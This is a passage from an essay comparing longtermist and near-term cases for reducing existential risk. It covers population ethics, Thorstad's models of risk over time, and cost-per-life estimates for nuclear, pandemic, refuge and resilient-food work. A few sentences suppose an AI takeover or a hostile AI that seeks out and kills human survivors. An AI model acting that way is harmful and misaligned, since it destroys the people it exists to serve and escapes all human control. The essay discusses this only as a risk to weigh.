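This is the non-identity problem. In a recorded talk, Parfit called the implication clearly false. He thought that killing future people and lowering their quality of life were just as bad when they were worse for nobody in particular, and had hoped that everyone would come to agree. In 1984 he wrote that officials deciding on nuclear energy should, if possible, not hear about the problem, because they were more likely to decide well if they falsely believed that a catastrophe would leave its victims worse off than the alternative would have.

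Karnofsky applies the same reasoning to climate change, whose worst effects may fall on people born decades from now. For almost everyone who will be alive in 2200, whether they exist at all depends on what we do. Someone who wants to treat later generations as equals, but sees no value in making them larger, therefore needs a looser principle. Karnofsky's non-utilitarian side suggests that it is good for better-off people to exist instead of worse-off people, but that adding extra people is neither good nor bad.

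But calling it "neutral" to create a person can't mean that creating them is exactly as good as not creating them. A couple might have no child, a child with a fairly good life, or the same child with a very good life. If having her is exactly as good as not having her in both cases, the fairly good life and the very good life must be equally good, which is absurd. A defender of neutrality could instead say that populations of different sizes can't be ranked. But then a flourishing future of a billion years doesn't rank above extinction.

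Most people think a couple has strong reason not to conceive a child who would suffer horribly all her life, but no duty to conceive a happy one. Philosophers call this the asymmetry. Karnofsky supposes that if humanity survives, there is a 99% chance of a flourishing civilization with 10<sup>18</sup> people, and a 1% chance of an equally large dystopia whose inhabitants wish they had never existed. If miserable lives count against the future and happy ones count for nothing, survival brings 10<sup>16</sup> expected miserable lives and no compensating good. Anyone who accepts this view should therefore hope for extinction.

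Hardly anyone hopes for extinction. To avoid the conclusion that we should, one has to hold that a flourishing civilization would make up for the risk of a dystopia, which means it must be at least about 1% as good as the dystopia is bad. Karnofsky's utilitarian argues that accepting this means admitting that extra happy lives have value. A defender of neutrality could reply that happy lives can offset miserable ones without adding any further value. Apart from the deaths it causes, extinction would then be neither better nor worse than survival.

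### Hybrid views and Karnofsky's verdict

Hybrid views give some value to creating good lives, but less than to helping people who already exist. If a couple lose a child and later have another, the second child's life is good but doesn't make up for the death. Hybrid views fit both judgments because they value the new life but give the death more weight. They seem closer to what most people believe than either the total view or strict neutrality.

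Saying that an extra life counts for less than a death prevented leaves open how much less. Karnofsky's utilitarian imagines someone who could either prevent 10,000 deaths in today's world or cut the risk of extinction by one in 100 million. He assumes a 1% chance that humanity will go on to number 10<sup>18</sup> people, so in expectation the cut in risk would save 100 million future lives but only about 80 people now alive. If an extra life counts for one hundredth of a death prevented, reducing the risk is still 100 times better. The two options are equally good if an extra life counts for about one ten-thousandth of a death prevented.

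A hybrid view can sound moderate and still lead to the same choices as the total view. The non-utilitarian tries to prevent this by suggesting that extra lives might matter less beyond some point. His opponent replies that enough of any benefit should outweigh everything else.

Parfit had a different objection to a similar idea, that the total value of happy lives can never exceed that of 10 billion such lives, while the badness of misery has no limit. If one life in a million is miserable, a population of 10<sup>18</sup> contains a trillion miserable lives, so on this view its existence is a disaster even though nearly everyone is happy. Limiting the badness of misery as well would fix this, but then the trillionth victim of torture would hardly matter.

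By the end, the non-utilitarian concedes that he would lose in a philosophy seminar, but he feels he has been tricked into seeing no alternative. He would rather prevent premature deaths and improve schools, which almost everyone agrees is good, than follow a theory to conclusions he dislikes. Karnofsky sympathizes with both sides. If he had $1 billion to give and these were the only arguments for reducing existential risk, he would spend a chunk of the money on reducing it, but probably not the majority.

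He is more persuaded by the argument that the risk from AI is very large and badly neglected, which doesn't depend on an unusual view about population. He is less convinced that he should work on such risks if they were very small. For someone with his mixed feelings, the near-term case is enough when the risk is large, but the value of extra lives is too doubtful to decide whether to work on a small one.

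### Reasons that don't depend on counting lives

Even if humanity survives, billions of people will die, many of them horribly and too soon. Mogensen observes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that extinction seems to differ from these deaths in that it leaves no one alive. Some philosophers say this matters because it prevents the happy lives that would have followed, but there are other explanations.

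In *The Precipice*, Ord gives five kinds of reason for protecting humanity. Two of them, the deaths of people alive now and the loss of a long future, are already familiar. The third concerns the past. Earlier generations built up knowledge, institutions and works of art over thousands of years. We can't repay them, but we can pass on what they left and perhaps put right some of the wrongs they did. The fourth concerns the character of civilization as a whole. Humanity, like a person, can be reckless or impatient, as it would be if it risked its whole future for a small gain now. The fifth is cosmic significance. If we are alone in the universe, extinction would remove the only beings who can tell right from wrong and act on the difference.

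These reasons are less independent than they look. Gambling with something is reckless only if it is worth keeping, so the argument from character already assumes that the future has value. The argument from cosmic significance depends on a guess about alien life. The appeal to the past may be the strongest of the three, since people who have never thought about population ethics often feel bound to pass on what they inherited, but it doesn't establish how much they should sacrifice to do so.

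Samuel Scheffler starts from the lives we lead now. He asks you to imagine that you will live out your natural span, but that everyone on Earth will die 30 days after you do. You lose no years of life, yet much of what you do might seem pointless. A cancer researcher whose cure is decades away would have little reason to go to work, and a composer might wonder whom the music was for. In a passage in Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, Scheffler concludes that humanity's survival matters more to us than our own, in the specific sense that humanity's imminent disappearance would do more damage to our ability to care about anything else than our own would.

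In *Why worry about future generations?*, Scheffler (2018) argues that our existing attachments, including love and interest, give us reasons to want humanity to continue under conditions in which future generations can flourish. These reasons don't rely on beneficence, the duty to do people good. For example, part of valuing friendship, singing or jokes is wanting them to continue to exist.

Scheffler's argument has elements of both framings, because it appeals to people alive now but rests on their concern that others come after them. It seems strongest for the next few generations. The cancer researcher's work depends on there being patients in 50 years, but not in a million, and most of us know that humanity will eventually end and still see a point in our work. An advocate could use the argument to explain why a disaster in 2150 should trouble someone who will be dead by then, but it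 would be less convincing as a case for settling other galaxies.

Johann Frick gives another explanation in *On the survival of humanity* (2017). He contrasts the idea that we should maximize the number of happy lives with the idea that humanity has final value, or is valuable for its own sake. The right response to such value may be to preserve what has it. We want a rare species or a great cathedral to last, but we don't feel obliged to produce as many as we can. Frick can therefore treat the death of the last 1% as a special loss without accepting that a huge population of barely tolerable lives would be an improvement.

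The drawback is that the number of future people matters much less to the argument. A few thousand people in a well-stocked refuge might preserve humanity nearly as well as 10 billion would. Riedener concludes more generally that if concern for the future doesn't depend on how many people it contains, it no longer outweighs all nearer concerns. A person who relies on Frick or Scheffler therefore has a reason to consider extinction worse than a disaster that kills 99% of people, but can't use it to show that a one-in-a-billion cut in extinction risk is worth thousands of present deaths.

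### Whether the end itself would be bad

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argues that people who would never be born have no complaint against human extinction. She uses T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if it breaks a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. She considers four objections to extinction: that millions of people would never be born, that rational life and civilization would disappear, that existing people would suffer or die, and that they would endure psychological trauma. She concludes that only the last two give anyone grounds to reject a principle that permits extinction. On her view, nobody would have acted wrongly if humanity ended without any involuntary harm to people alive at the time.

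Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, reply to both Finneron-Burns and Frick that people who might never exist may still have a claim to exist. But if we ignored such a claim, the person would never exist, so it is hard to see who would hold it. Finneron-Burns's conclusion, however, concerns only which acts are wrong, and an outcome can be very bad even if nobody did anything wrong to bring it about.

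In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) separates Going Extinct, the process, from Being Extinct, the state that follows. Nearly everyone agrees that Going Extinct would be terrible if it involved suffering and early death. On what Torres calls an equivalence view, the badness of extinction lies entirely in Going Extinct, so a catastrophe gets worse with each death until everyone has died, and no worse after that. On further-loss views like Parfit's, Being Extinct adds to the badness, by an amount that may be small or enormous.

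The two kinds of view disagree about voluntary extinction. If everyone freely decided to have no children, the 19th-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick would have called it the greatest of conceivable crimes, while an equivalence theorist would find nothing to object to. One reply to Torres is that an absence can be bad without being unpleasant. Death, for example, may be bad for the person who dies even though she feels nothing afterwards. But the comparison is imperfect, because the person who died has lost something, which can't be true of people who never exist.

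Torres mostly accepts the equivalence view but still wants strong measures against catastrophes that could kill everyone. The deaths of over 8 billion people would be worse than anyone can properly imagine, and victims who knew that everything was ending would suffer in ways that an ordinary disaster doesn't cause. Most people who think an empty world would be better still reject mass killing as a way to bring it about. The philosopher David Benatar, for instance, accepts extinction only if it comes about through people choosing not to have children. Wars, pandemics and AI disasters would kill people without their consent, so all these writers can support the near-term case for preventing them.

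The two sides differ in tone and in how far they would go. Torres quotes a 2013 article by Peter Singer, Nick Beckstead and Matthew Wage, who wrote that billions of painful deaths would be far from the worst thing about extinction. A reader who holds an equivalence view will find that claim chilling, and evidence about AI or pathogens will not change her mind.

### Caring less about the distant future

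Riedener accepts nearly all of the longtermist's claims, including that extra lives have value. He denies only that we should care as much about people in the far future as about our contemporaries. He doesn't think ordinary loyalties can justify caring less about them. You may owe more to friends and relatives than to strangers, but you should still care a good deal about strangers, and the far future could contain an astronomical number of them.

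He offers two other reasons. One is authenticity, by which he means acting only on values you genuinely appreciate. In his example, Leah teaches Zen but finds meditation tedious and doesn't really believe the philosophy, so something is wrong with her life even if Zen is excellent. Riedener thinks we are in her position toward people a million years from now. They may have senses and relationships we can't imagine, and perhaps an art that consists of moving magnets around the audience. We can want their lives to go well in the abstract, but we can't appreciate what would make them good.

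The other reason concerns meaning in life. Suppose Egan donates sperm and Djamila raises the resulting child, Imani, who has a very good life. Egan helped bring about Imani's life, but it gives more meaning to Djamila's life than to his, because Imani's virtues and interests reflect who Djamila is. Our influence on people in a million years would be far more accidental than Egan's on Imani.

Riedener's argument depends on a good life consisting of many different goods, such as friendship and achievement. If pleasure were all that mattered, we could appreciate our descendants' pleasure well enough. The argument also fits individuals better than institutions. Kaya, a politician in his example who cares about schools in Eritrea, might be alienated from her own life if she gave them up for the sake of people in the year one million, but a finance ministry has no life of its own to be alienated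 from. Riedener does apply his conclusion to the United States, which he thinks should help Ukraine for the Ukrainians' sake, even if something else would do more for the distant future. His argument opposes strong longtermism but is compatible with a weaker form, and he also thinks that the United States should spend more on AI safety and that we should all plausibly do much more for the long term than we do now.

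Hupfer worries about what would happen to people in need today if longtermists always acted on estimates of how many lives a donation saves. She cites estimates by Greaves and MacAskill that $100 can save 0.025 lives through malaria nets, 300,000 through deflecting asteroids, 200 million through preparing for pandemics and one trillion through preventing an AI takeover. One donor who follows these estimates does little damage, but if all rich donors did so for decades, poor countries would lose much of the help they would otherwise receive. She compares this to a law that doesn't mention a minority group but gradually diverts resources to its better-off neighbours.

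Longtermists usually reply that their projects mustn't cause serious harm in the short term. Hupfer finds this rule either too strong or too weak. If it is absolute and years of diverted aid count as serious harm, it forbids the longtermist programme altogether. If high enough stakes can override it, it will always be overridden, because trillions of lives are always at stake. She concludes that longtermists must either accept the neglect of present people or find a new principle that sometimes gives present people priority. She rejects several candidates for that principle.

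Discounting extra lives won't provide that principle. On these figures, even if each extra life counts for a millionth of a life saved today, spending $100 on preventing an AI takeover is still worth a million lives. Reserving a fixed share of the budget for present need, which is roughly Karnofsky's conclusion, would protect present need much better, though nothing in the longtermist argument determines how large that share should be.

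Hupfer's claim that shifting aid is a serious harm is disputable, because many people distinguish between injuring someone and ceasing to help them. The near-term framing doesn't guarantee that the poor come first either. A donor who counted only people alive now, and trusted Lifland's estimate that reducing AI risk saves lives more cheaply than malaria nets, would also fund AI risk reduction instead of nets.

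## How much value the long future adds to a reduction in risk

Anyone who thinks extra future lives are good still has to estimate how many a project would save. In 2013, Bostrom assumed that Earth would stay habitable for another billion years and support at least a billion people at a time, which leaves room for 10<sup>16</sup> lives of normal length. He called this his most conservative estimate because it ignores space settlement and digital minds. On this estimate, cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point (10<sup>−8</sup>) would be worth at least 100 million lives.

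In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) estimate the number of future people by averaging over many possible futures. If humanity lasts another million years on Earth, with 10 billion people in each century, there will be 10<sup>14</sup> more people. If it settles the Milky Way, there could be 10<sup>36</sup>, so even a 0.01% chance of that adds 10<sup>32</sup> to the expected number. Nearly all of the average therefore comes from the largest future to which they give any real chance.

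Their asteroid estimate of 300,000 lives per $100, which Hupfer quoted, uses a lower figure of 10<sup>24</sup> future people. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of their argument, spending $1.2 billion to find every remaining asteroid more than 10 kilometres across would cut the chance of extinction in the next hundred years by 1 in 300 billion. That works out at well under a cent per life. The philosopher David Thorstad (2023) reports in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that they put the cost of the asteroid searches of the 1980s and 1990s at 14 cents per life.

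If humanity never leaves Earth, the same search looks like a poor use of money. With 10<sup>14</sup> future people, the $1.2 billion saves about 330 lives in expectation, at $3.6 million each, which is hundreds of times what it costs to save a life with malaria nets. It is also uncertain whether an impact could kill everyone, so Newberry, in *How cost effective are efforts to detect near Earth Objects*, calculates the value of searching for each case.

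### If the danger never passes

If we multiply a cut in this century's risk by the value of the whole future, we assume that humanity will survive the later centuries if it survives this one. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad tests that assumption with a simple model from Ord, in which every century of human life has the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*.

1. Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − *r*, the next one as well with probability (1 − *r*)<sup>2</sup>, and so on.
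2. The expected value of the future is *v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)<sup>2</sup> + …, which adds up to **v(1 − r)/r**. That is 4*v* if the risk is 20% and 999*v* if it is 0.1%.
3. A project cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, so the chance of surviving the century rises by *f* × *r*.
4. Survivors get this century, worth *v*, and then a future worth *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. Together these come to *v*/*r*.
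5. The project is therefore worth *f* × *r* × *v*/*r*, or **f × v**.

The value of cutting the risk by a given fraction does not depend on how high the risk is. When the risk is high, the project reduces the chance of extinction by more, but the future it protects is shorter in the same proportion. Halving a 20% risk is therefore worth exactly as much as halving a 2% risk, and removing all of this century's risk gains only one extra century.

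Thorstad then tests whether changes to the model can restore the large values. With a risk of 20% and a relative cut of 1% in this century's risk, the basic model gives 0.01*v*. If the cut also applies to every later century, the gain is still only 0.05*v*. Growth can add more, even if the cut applies only to this century. The gain is 0.05*v* if the value of a century rises in proportion to the time elapsed, 0.45*v* if it rises with the square of the time, and about 6*v* if it rises with the cube, as it might for a civilization that spread through space in every direction. But growth adds far more when the risk is low, because humanity is then more likely to reach the valuable later centuries.

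### If the danger passes

Now suppose the risk is *r* this century but falls to *s* in every later one. People who survive this century get a future worth *v*/*s* in total, and the project's value becomes **f × r × v/s**.

With *r* at 20%, *f* at 1% and *s* at 0.01%, the gain is 0.01 × 0.2 × 10,000*v*, or 20*v*. If the risk stayed at 20%, the same project would be worth 0.01*v*, 2,000 times less. The very large values in the longtermist framing therefore depend on humanity reaching existential security, a lasting state in which the risk is very low in every century.

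Thorstad calls this assumption the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan's. The dangerous period must also be short, because a project that gets humanity through this century does little good if the next forty are just as dangerous. His formula gives these values for a cut of one hundredth in this century's 20% risk:

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
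|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2*v* | 0.16*v* | 0.09*v* | 0.04*v* | 0.01*v* |
| 0.1% | 2*v* | 1.6*v* | 0.8*v* | 0.3*v* | 0.01*v* |
| 0.01% | 20*v* | 16*v* | 8*v* | 2.7*v* | 0.01*v* |

### Whether the danger will pass

People who think the risk is high usually blame new technology. Thorstad points out that later technology will be even more powerful, so by the same reasoning the risk might rise. He considers three arguments that the risk will fall.

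Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Thorstad asks how this would work in practice and takes international unity as an example. A world government would have about six times as many citizens to protect as China or India, and 20 times as many as a country with 5% of the world's people. Even compared with the smaller country, it would have only 20 times as much reason to reduce the risk, while the fall from 20% to 0.01% is 2,000-fold. Having 20 times as much reason might reduce the risk by a factor of more or less than 20, but nobody has explained where the rest of the reduction would come from.

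In Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 economic model, as people get richer, another purchase matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. Under a range of assumptions, this eventually drives existential risk towards zero. Thorstad thinks this is among the best arguments available, but he has two main doubts. First, the model treats consumption as the cause of the risk, whereas the risks from engineered pathogens and AI come from research. Research into safety can itself be dangerous, because a system that can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it. Second, the model describes a society that spends its money optimally, whereas governments have so far neglected these risks.

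Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks together at only 1 in 10,000 this century, against 1 in 6 for existential risk as a whole. An AI that had taken control of Earth could probably overcome a colony on Mars. Settlements many light years apart would be safer, but they will not exist for millennia.

Thorstad leaves out a fourth argument, that advanced AI might itself end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilization under a single authority able to manage every other risk. He says the question is too large for his paper, but the gap is serious because AI is the largest single risk on Ord's list and many longtermists expect it to determine how the century turns out. Some of the danger from AI may also come only once, during the first attempt to build machines more capable than people, whereas nuclear weapons are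 a threat for as long as they exist. If that attempt goes well, existential risk could fall sharply even without much growth in wisdom, though it could also rise if the machines make new weapons easy to invent.

Thorstad's objections show that nobody has established the time of perils hypothesis, but a longtermist only needs it to be reasonably likely. If there is a 10% chance that the risk falls to 0.01% after this century, that chance alone is worth 2*v*, or 200 times the gain under constant risk. The possibility of such a fall contributes more than the constant-risk future does unless she is over 99.95% sure that it won't happen, and doubts about three arguments don't justify that much confidence.

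### Thorstad's three mistakes

In *Three mistakes*, Thorstad applies similar reasoning to published estimates. He thinks Bostrom's calculation confuses the risk in one century with the total risk over all of them. A 10<sup>−8</sup> reduction in risk is worth Bostrom's 100 million lives only if it raises humanity's chance of lasting the full billion years by that much. But the risk per century must be below about two in a million for humanity to have even a 10<sup>−8</sup> chance of lasting that long, and this is roughly 100,000 times lower than the 15–20% that many longtermists give for this century. If a project reduces only this century's risk by 10<sup>−8</sup>, and the risk stays at 20% per century afterwards, the expected benefit falls from 100 million lives to about 50.

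The second mistake is to ignore other dangers. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, whose figures Lewis borrowed, considered a $250 billion programme that cuts the risk of biological extinction by one hundredth. They assumed that humanity would otherwise last a million years with 10 billion people. Thorstad adds a total risk of 20% per century from all causes, then also limits the programme's effect to this century. The table gives the lowest cost per year of life under each of their three ways of estimating the biological risk:

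| Biological risk per century | Original estimate | With other risks included | This century's risk only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2% | $0.13 | $50 | $250 |
| Up to 0.014% | $18 | $7,100 | $35,000 |
| Up to 0.008% | $31 | $12,500 | $60,000 |

Thorstad assumes that the best global health programmes cost about $100 per year of life. Only the $50 estimate is lower than this, and no estimate is lower if the programme affects only this century. These results depend heavily on the risk staying at 20%. If it falls to 0.01% after this century, the future is again worth about as much as Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed, and their original cost estimates apply again. So for this programme, the second mistake is serious only if the time of perils hypothesis is false.

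The third mistake Thorstad identifies, neglecting how populations change, doesn't depend on that hypothesis. Longtermists often estimate how many people will live in the future by multiplying the number Earth could support by the time available. But women now have about 2.3 children on average, down from over 5 in 1965, and many countries are below the two or so needed to keep numbers steady. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which the average settles at 1.66. Only 20 to 30 billion more people would then ever be born, even without a catastrophe. MacAskill's estimate, based on 10 billion people per century for 500 million years, is over a million times larger.

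Religious or other groups with large families might eventually reverse the decline. Thorstad replies that fertility is falling in those groups too, and that children don't reliably copy their parents' family size. This makes the decline a reasonable forecast for the next century or two, but extending the forecast to human extinction assumes that no society will ever find a way, or a reason, to have more children. The forecast also leaves out digital minds, which could multiply without anyone raising them.

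### Whether extinction is a special case

Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden make a different use of population models in their chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*. They accept that future lives count equally and that most of them lie far ahead, but they question whether preventing extinction is the best way to protect them. The usual argument assumes that humanity would recover from any smaller disaster, and that saving lives is the cheapest way to make the future population larger. They find that each of the standard models conflicts with at least one of these assumptions:

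- In one model, custom decides how many children people have. A disaster that kills half the population gives the survivors no reason to have larger families, so every later generation is half as large as it would have been.
- In the Malthusian model, named after the economist Thomas Malthus, natural resources limit the population. Survivors have more land and food each, so their numbers recover. But a permanent increase in resources would then enlarge every later generation, and may do so more cheaply than saving lives.
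- In the model of Robert Barro and Gary Becker, parents weigh the cost of children against other things they want. After a disaster labour is scarce and wages are high, so time spent on children costs more. On Alexandrie and Eden's figures, a disaster that kills about 35% of people reduces the long-run population by more than twice that proportion.

One way to compare dangers is to divide the share of all present and future lives lost by the share of present lives lost. Extinction scores 1, and so does a war that kills half the population and destroys half the factories. Each survivor of the war has as much capital as before, so wages don't change, nothing prompts people to have more children, and half of future lives are lost too. If governments already divide their safety spending so that the last dollar saves as many present lives whichever danger it goes to, a donor should choose the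 danger with the highest score. The donor would then do no more good by helping to prevent extinction than by helping to prevent such a war.

That assumption about governments is doubtful. If they neglect the rarest and worst dangers, as Shulman and Thornley believe, a donor's money should achieve more when spent on those dangers. Economists also developed these models to explain ordinary family decisions, and Alexandrie and Eden have to assume that the models hold indefinitely. They accept that preventing extinction may be worth as much as longtermists think, and claim only that extinction isn't uniquely worth preventing.

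This result matters most for Parfit's comparison. If custom determines family size, a war that kills 99% of people also destroys 99% of the future, and Parfit was wrong to think that killing the last 1% makes the greater difference. Malaria nets would also enlarge every later generation, in proportion to the lives they save now. Counting future people would multiply the value of nets and of preventing extinction by the same amount, so a donor would again compare them by cost per life saved today.

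### Other paths for risk and value

The research organization Rethink Priorities has tried to cover more of the possible futures. Muñoz Morán, in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, combines four paths for risk with five for the value of each year. He measures the results in years of life for the whole world at its 2023 level. For a project that cuts the risk by 0.01% of its original level for five years, some of the results are:

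| Path of the risk | Value stays constant | Value grows with the square of time | Value grows with the cube of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0005 | 0.025 | 0.34 |
| Gradual decline | 0.0005 | 0.033 | 0.56 |
| One dangerous period | 0.0089 | 182 | 54,600 |
| Two dangerous periods | 0.0073 | 147 | 44,100 |

The lowest figure for the project's value equals about four hours of life for everyone on Earth, and the highest about 55,000 years. If the world's value stays constant, the project is only 18 times as valuable with a single dangerous period as it is under constant risk. Its value becomes huge when the danger passes and the world also keeps getting better. A second dangerous period reduces the gain by only about a fifth, so the hypothesis of a single period doesn't have to be exactly right, although a long series of such periods would reduce the gain more.

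The project's effect also has to last. Extending it from five years to 50 makes the project about ten times as valuable in most of these cases, but Muñoz Morán doubts that many projects reduce risk for more than 50 years. A later government may repeal a law, or someone else might have achieved the same thing a few years later anyway. Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?* concludes that reducing risk has vast value only in certain scenarios, each of which requires many assumptions.

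Some critics doubt that anyone can predictably affect the distant future. Christian Tarsney includes that doubt in his calculation as a constant yearly chance that some later event wipes out whatever difference we made. According to Thorstad, Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. One gives people alive now 10,000 years of healthy life for certain, and the other slightly raises the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years. Tarsney assumes that the survivors then spread to other stars at a tenth of the speed of light. Protecting survival is the better choice if the chance of losing the benefit is below about 1.3% per century.

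Thorstad thinks settlers would stay on each new planet for about a thousand years before moving on. That assumption slows the expansion to a twentieth of Tarsney's speed and lowers the threshold to about 0.15% per century. So unpredictability doesn't defeat the longtermist argument by itself, but even with very optimistic assumptions about space settlement, the argument requires later risks to be far below today's.

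### How large the premium is

These models also show how much the longtermist framing adds to the near-term one. If everyone died now, people alive today would lose about 260 billion years of life, at Lewis's average of 32.5 years each. A full century with 10 billion people contains a trillion years. On the total view, the loss from extinction would be:

| What happens if humanity survives this century | Years of life lost through extinction now | Compared with the loss to people alive today |
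|---|---|---|
| Births decline as Geruso and Spears project, with no catastrophe | About 2 trillion | 6 to 10 times |
| The risk stays at 20% per century | 5 trillion | 19 times |
| The risk stays at 1% per century | 100 trillion | 380 times |
| The risk is 20% for four more centuries, then 0.01% | 4,100 trillion | 16,000 times |
| The risk falls to 0.01% immediately | 10,000 trillion | 38,000 times |

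Thorstad's argument is therefore strong against the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value, but much weaker against the claim that future generations make a practical difference. Even a permanent risk of 20% gives a figure of 19, within Benjamin Todd's range of 10 to 100 for making existential risk the top priority. The declining-population case barely reaches that range, so a donor's decision there could again depend on the price of malaria nets.

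The largest figures come from multiplying a tiny probability by a vast payoff, which raises a further worry. Someone who always follows such calculations would let a million people die for a one-in-a-trillion chance of filling the galaxy. Philosophers call this fanaticism. Greaves and MacAskill drop most of their assumptions without changing their conclusion, but they say it may depend on how they treat very small probabilities. Their asteroid estimate multiplies a 1-in-300-billion cut in risk by the value of a future that probably requires leaving Earth. By contrast, a large programme that cut a 20% risk to 19.8% would have a 1 in 500 chance of saving humanity, which is at least as large as the risks people pay to avoid when they buy safer cars. If the risk then stayed at 1% per century, the programme's total value would be hundreds of times its value to people alive now, even if nobody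 settled another planet.

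## Which projects the two framings rank differently

A long future can make preventing extinction worth hundreds of times more, but if two projects both prevent extinction, their value rises in the same proportion and their ranking stays the same. The ranking changes only if one project does more for people alive now and the other does more for everyone who comes later. In *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, Alexander thought such cases were rare and seldom affected practice. Nuclear war and engineered disease, which he listed as causes that both framings support, pose a difficulty for his view.

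### Nuclear war and engineered disease

Lifland put the chance of a nuclear war in the next hundred years at 40%, from a range of 10–85% given by 80,000 Hours, and assumed that it would kill 5 billion people. For engineered disease he used Ord's 3% and assumed that everyone would die. Suppose a donor can cut either danger by one hundredth:

- For nuclear war, 5 billion × 40% × 1% saves 20 million expected lives.
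- For engineered disease, 8 billion × 3% × 1% saves 2.4 million.

Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at 5%, and on that figure the two projects save almost the same number of people. Nuclear war looks like the better target by a factor of eight if the 40% figure is used instead, but that figure is for nuclear war in general, while 5 billion is the average death toll of a full-scale war.

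A donor who cares mainly about humanity's survival would use different probabilities. Most nuclear wars would leave survivors who could eventually rebuild, so Ord puts the existential risk from nuclear war at 0.1% this century, compared with 3% for engineered disease.

| What the donor counts | Nuclear war | Engineered disease | Better target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present lives, with a 40% chance of war | 20 million | 2.4 million | Nuclear war, by 8 times |
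| Present lives, with a 5% chance of war | 2.5 million | 2.4 million | About equal |
| Present lives, with a 3% chance of war | 1.5 million | 2.4 million | Disease, by 1.6 times |
| Existential risk removed | 0.001 points | 0.03 points | Disease, by 30 times |

The 3% in the third row is close to Shulman and Thornley's own estimate. They also cite a much higher estimate for war between the United States and Russia, 0.38% a year, or about 32% over a century. For a donor who counts only present lives, nuclear war is the better target if the chance of a full-scale war is above about 5%, so two such donors could disagree just because they trust different forecasters.

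The table assumes that cutting each risk by one hundredth costs the same. Lifland said he assumed this too, but he priced the cut in nuclear risk at $25 billion, or $1,250 per life, while his optimistic adjustment for disease lowered the price of that cut to about $2.5 billion, or $1,000 per life. The two causes look equally good in his results only because he made disease risk ten times cheaper to reduce. If both cuts cost $25 billion, saving a life by preventing disease would cost about $10,400.

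Ord's 3% also leaves out pandemics that kill many people without ending humanity. In a 2008 survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that an engineered pandemic would kill at least a billion people before 2100, and a 2% chance that one would cause extinction. Given those answers and today's population, pandemics short of extinction account for at least a third of the expected deaths from engineered pandemics. A commenter on Lifland's post found that, in the same survey, wars short of extinction accounted for more expected deaths than any other danger. Someone who counts only present people might therefore rank preventing great-power war above both of Lifland's options.

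In the longtermist framing, the factor of 30 is probably too high, because a nuclear war would make humanity more vulnerable to later disasters. If a full-scale war had a 5% chance of happening and would raise the chance of a later existential catastrophe by ten percentage points, it would add 0.5 points to Ord's estimate of 0.1%. Disease would then be only five times as important. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) adds that such a war might destroy existing democracies and leave behind a less trusting and cooperative culture. It concludes that longtermists shouldn't assume that extinction-level threats come first.

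Shulman and Thornley's proposed programme allows up to $10 billion over ten years for nuclear risk and about $300 billion for biological risk. They say a strong longtermist government with the same total budget would probably move some of the nuclear money to AI and pandemics. They expect this shift to reduce existential risk only slightly, since the best work on AI and pandemics would already be funded.

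### Refuges and recovery plans

Suppose a refuge costs $1 billion and holds 10,000 people, who could wait out a catastrophe there and later rebuild. Suppose also that there is a 3% chance that a disease kills everyone outside, and that if it does, there is a 10% chance that the people inside escape infection and their descendants recover. The refuge then saves 30 people in expectation, at about $33 million each. That is 6,000 times the cost of saving a life with malaria nets, and more than twice the value the U.S. Department of Transportation assigns to a life.

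The same refuge cuts existential risk by 0.3 percentage points, at a cost of $33 million per 0.01 points. That is a third of the lowest price the fund in Lifland's comparison hoped to pay. These inputs are only illustrative, but a refuge would have to be thousands of times better at saving present lives for a donor who counts only those lives to prefer it to nets.

One commenter on Alexander's post wrote that someone who counts only present people may see a rise in deaths from 99% to 100% of humanity as no worse than a rise from 80% to 81%. Another thought that bunkers and recovery plans don't make much sense on the near-term view, whereas longtermists have reason to care a great deal about whether the last few people survive.

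How much longtermists should spend on refuges depends on which disasters they expect. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin argued on Twitter that even a terrible engineered pandemic would more likely kill 99.99% of people than everyone, while a hostile AI would leave nobody. If 800,000 people survived a pandemic outside any shelter, stored seeds and technical manuals might do more for recovery than a refuge. Neither would help much against an AI that sought out survivors. MacAskill thinks most people who work on existential risk expect the large majority of it to come from AI, so even committed longtermists might give refuges a modest share of their money.

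Shulman and Thornley propose a $400 billion programme that does not include refuges. They also imagine citizens paying $1.65 billion a year for the distant future, and refuges would have to be funded from that money.

### Food after a nuclear war

Both framings support work on resilient food, which people could still produce if smoke blocked the sun for years. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that famine after a war between the United States and Russia would kill 5.5 billion people on average. Shulman's estimate is lower, partly because he thinks emergency measures are more likely to work, but he and Thornley still expect billions of deaths. Some climate researchers doubt that the smoke would have such severe effects.

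With a 5% chance of war and 5 billion deaths from famine, the expected toll is 250 million. If $300 million of research and planning prevented one in a hundred of those deaths, it would save 2.5 million people at $120 each. It would match malaria nets on cost per life saved even if it prevented only one in 4,600. Allowing for people who will die of other causes before any war comes would roughly triple these costs, but if the work prevented one in a hundred deaths, it would still save lives for much less than malaria nets do.

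Longtermists also have reason to fund resilient food, because starvation and fighting over food could turn a war into a permanent collapse. But if nuclear war carries only 0.1% existential risk, they may rank it well below AI safety. It is therefore odd that one commenter on Alexander's post listed resilient food with refuges as something that might look less effective to people who count only present lives. Another replied that it was probably highly cost-effective for them, and the calculation above supports this.

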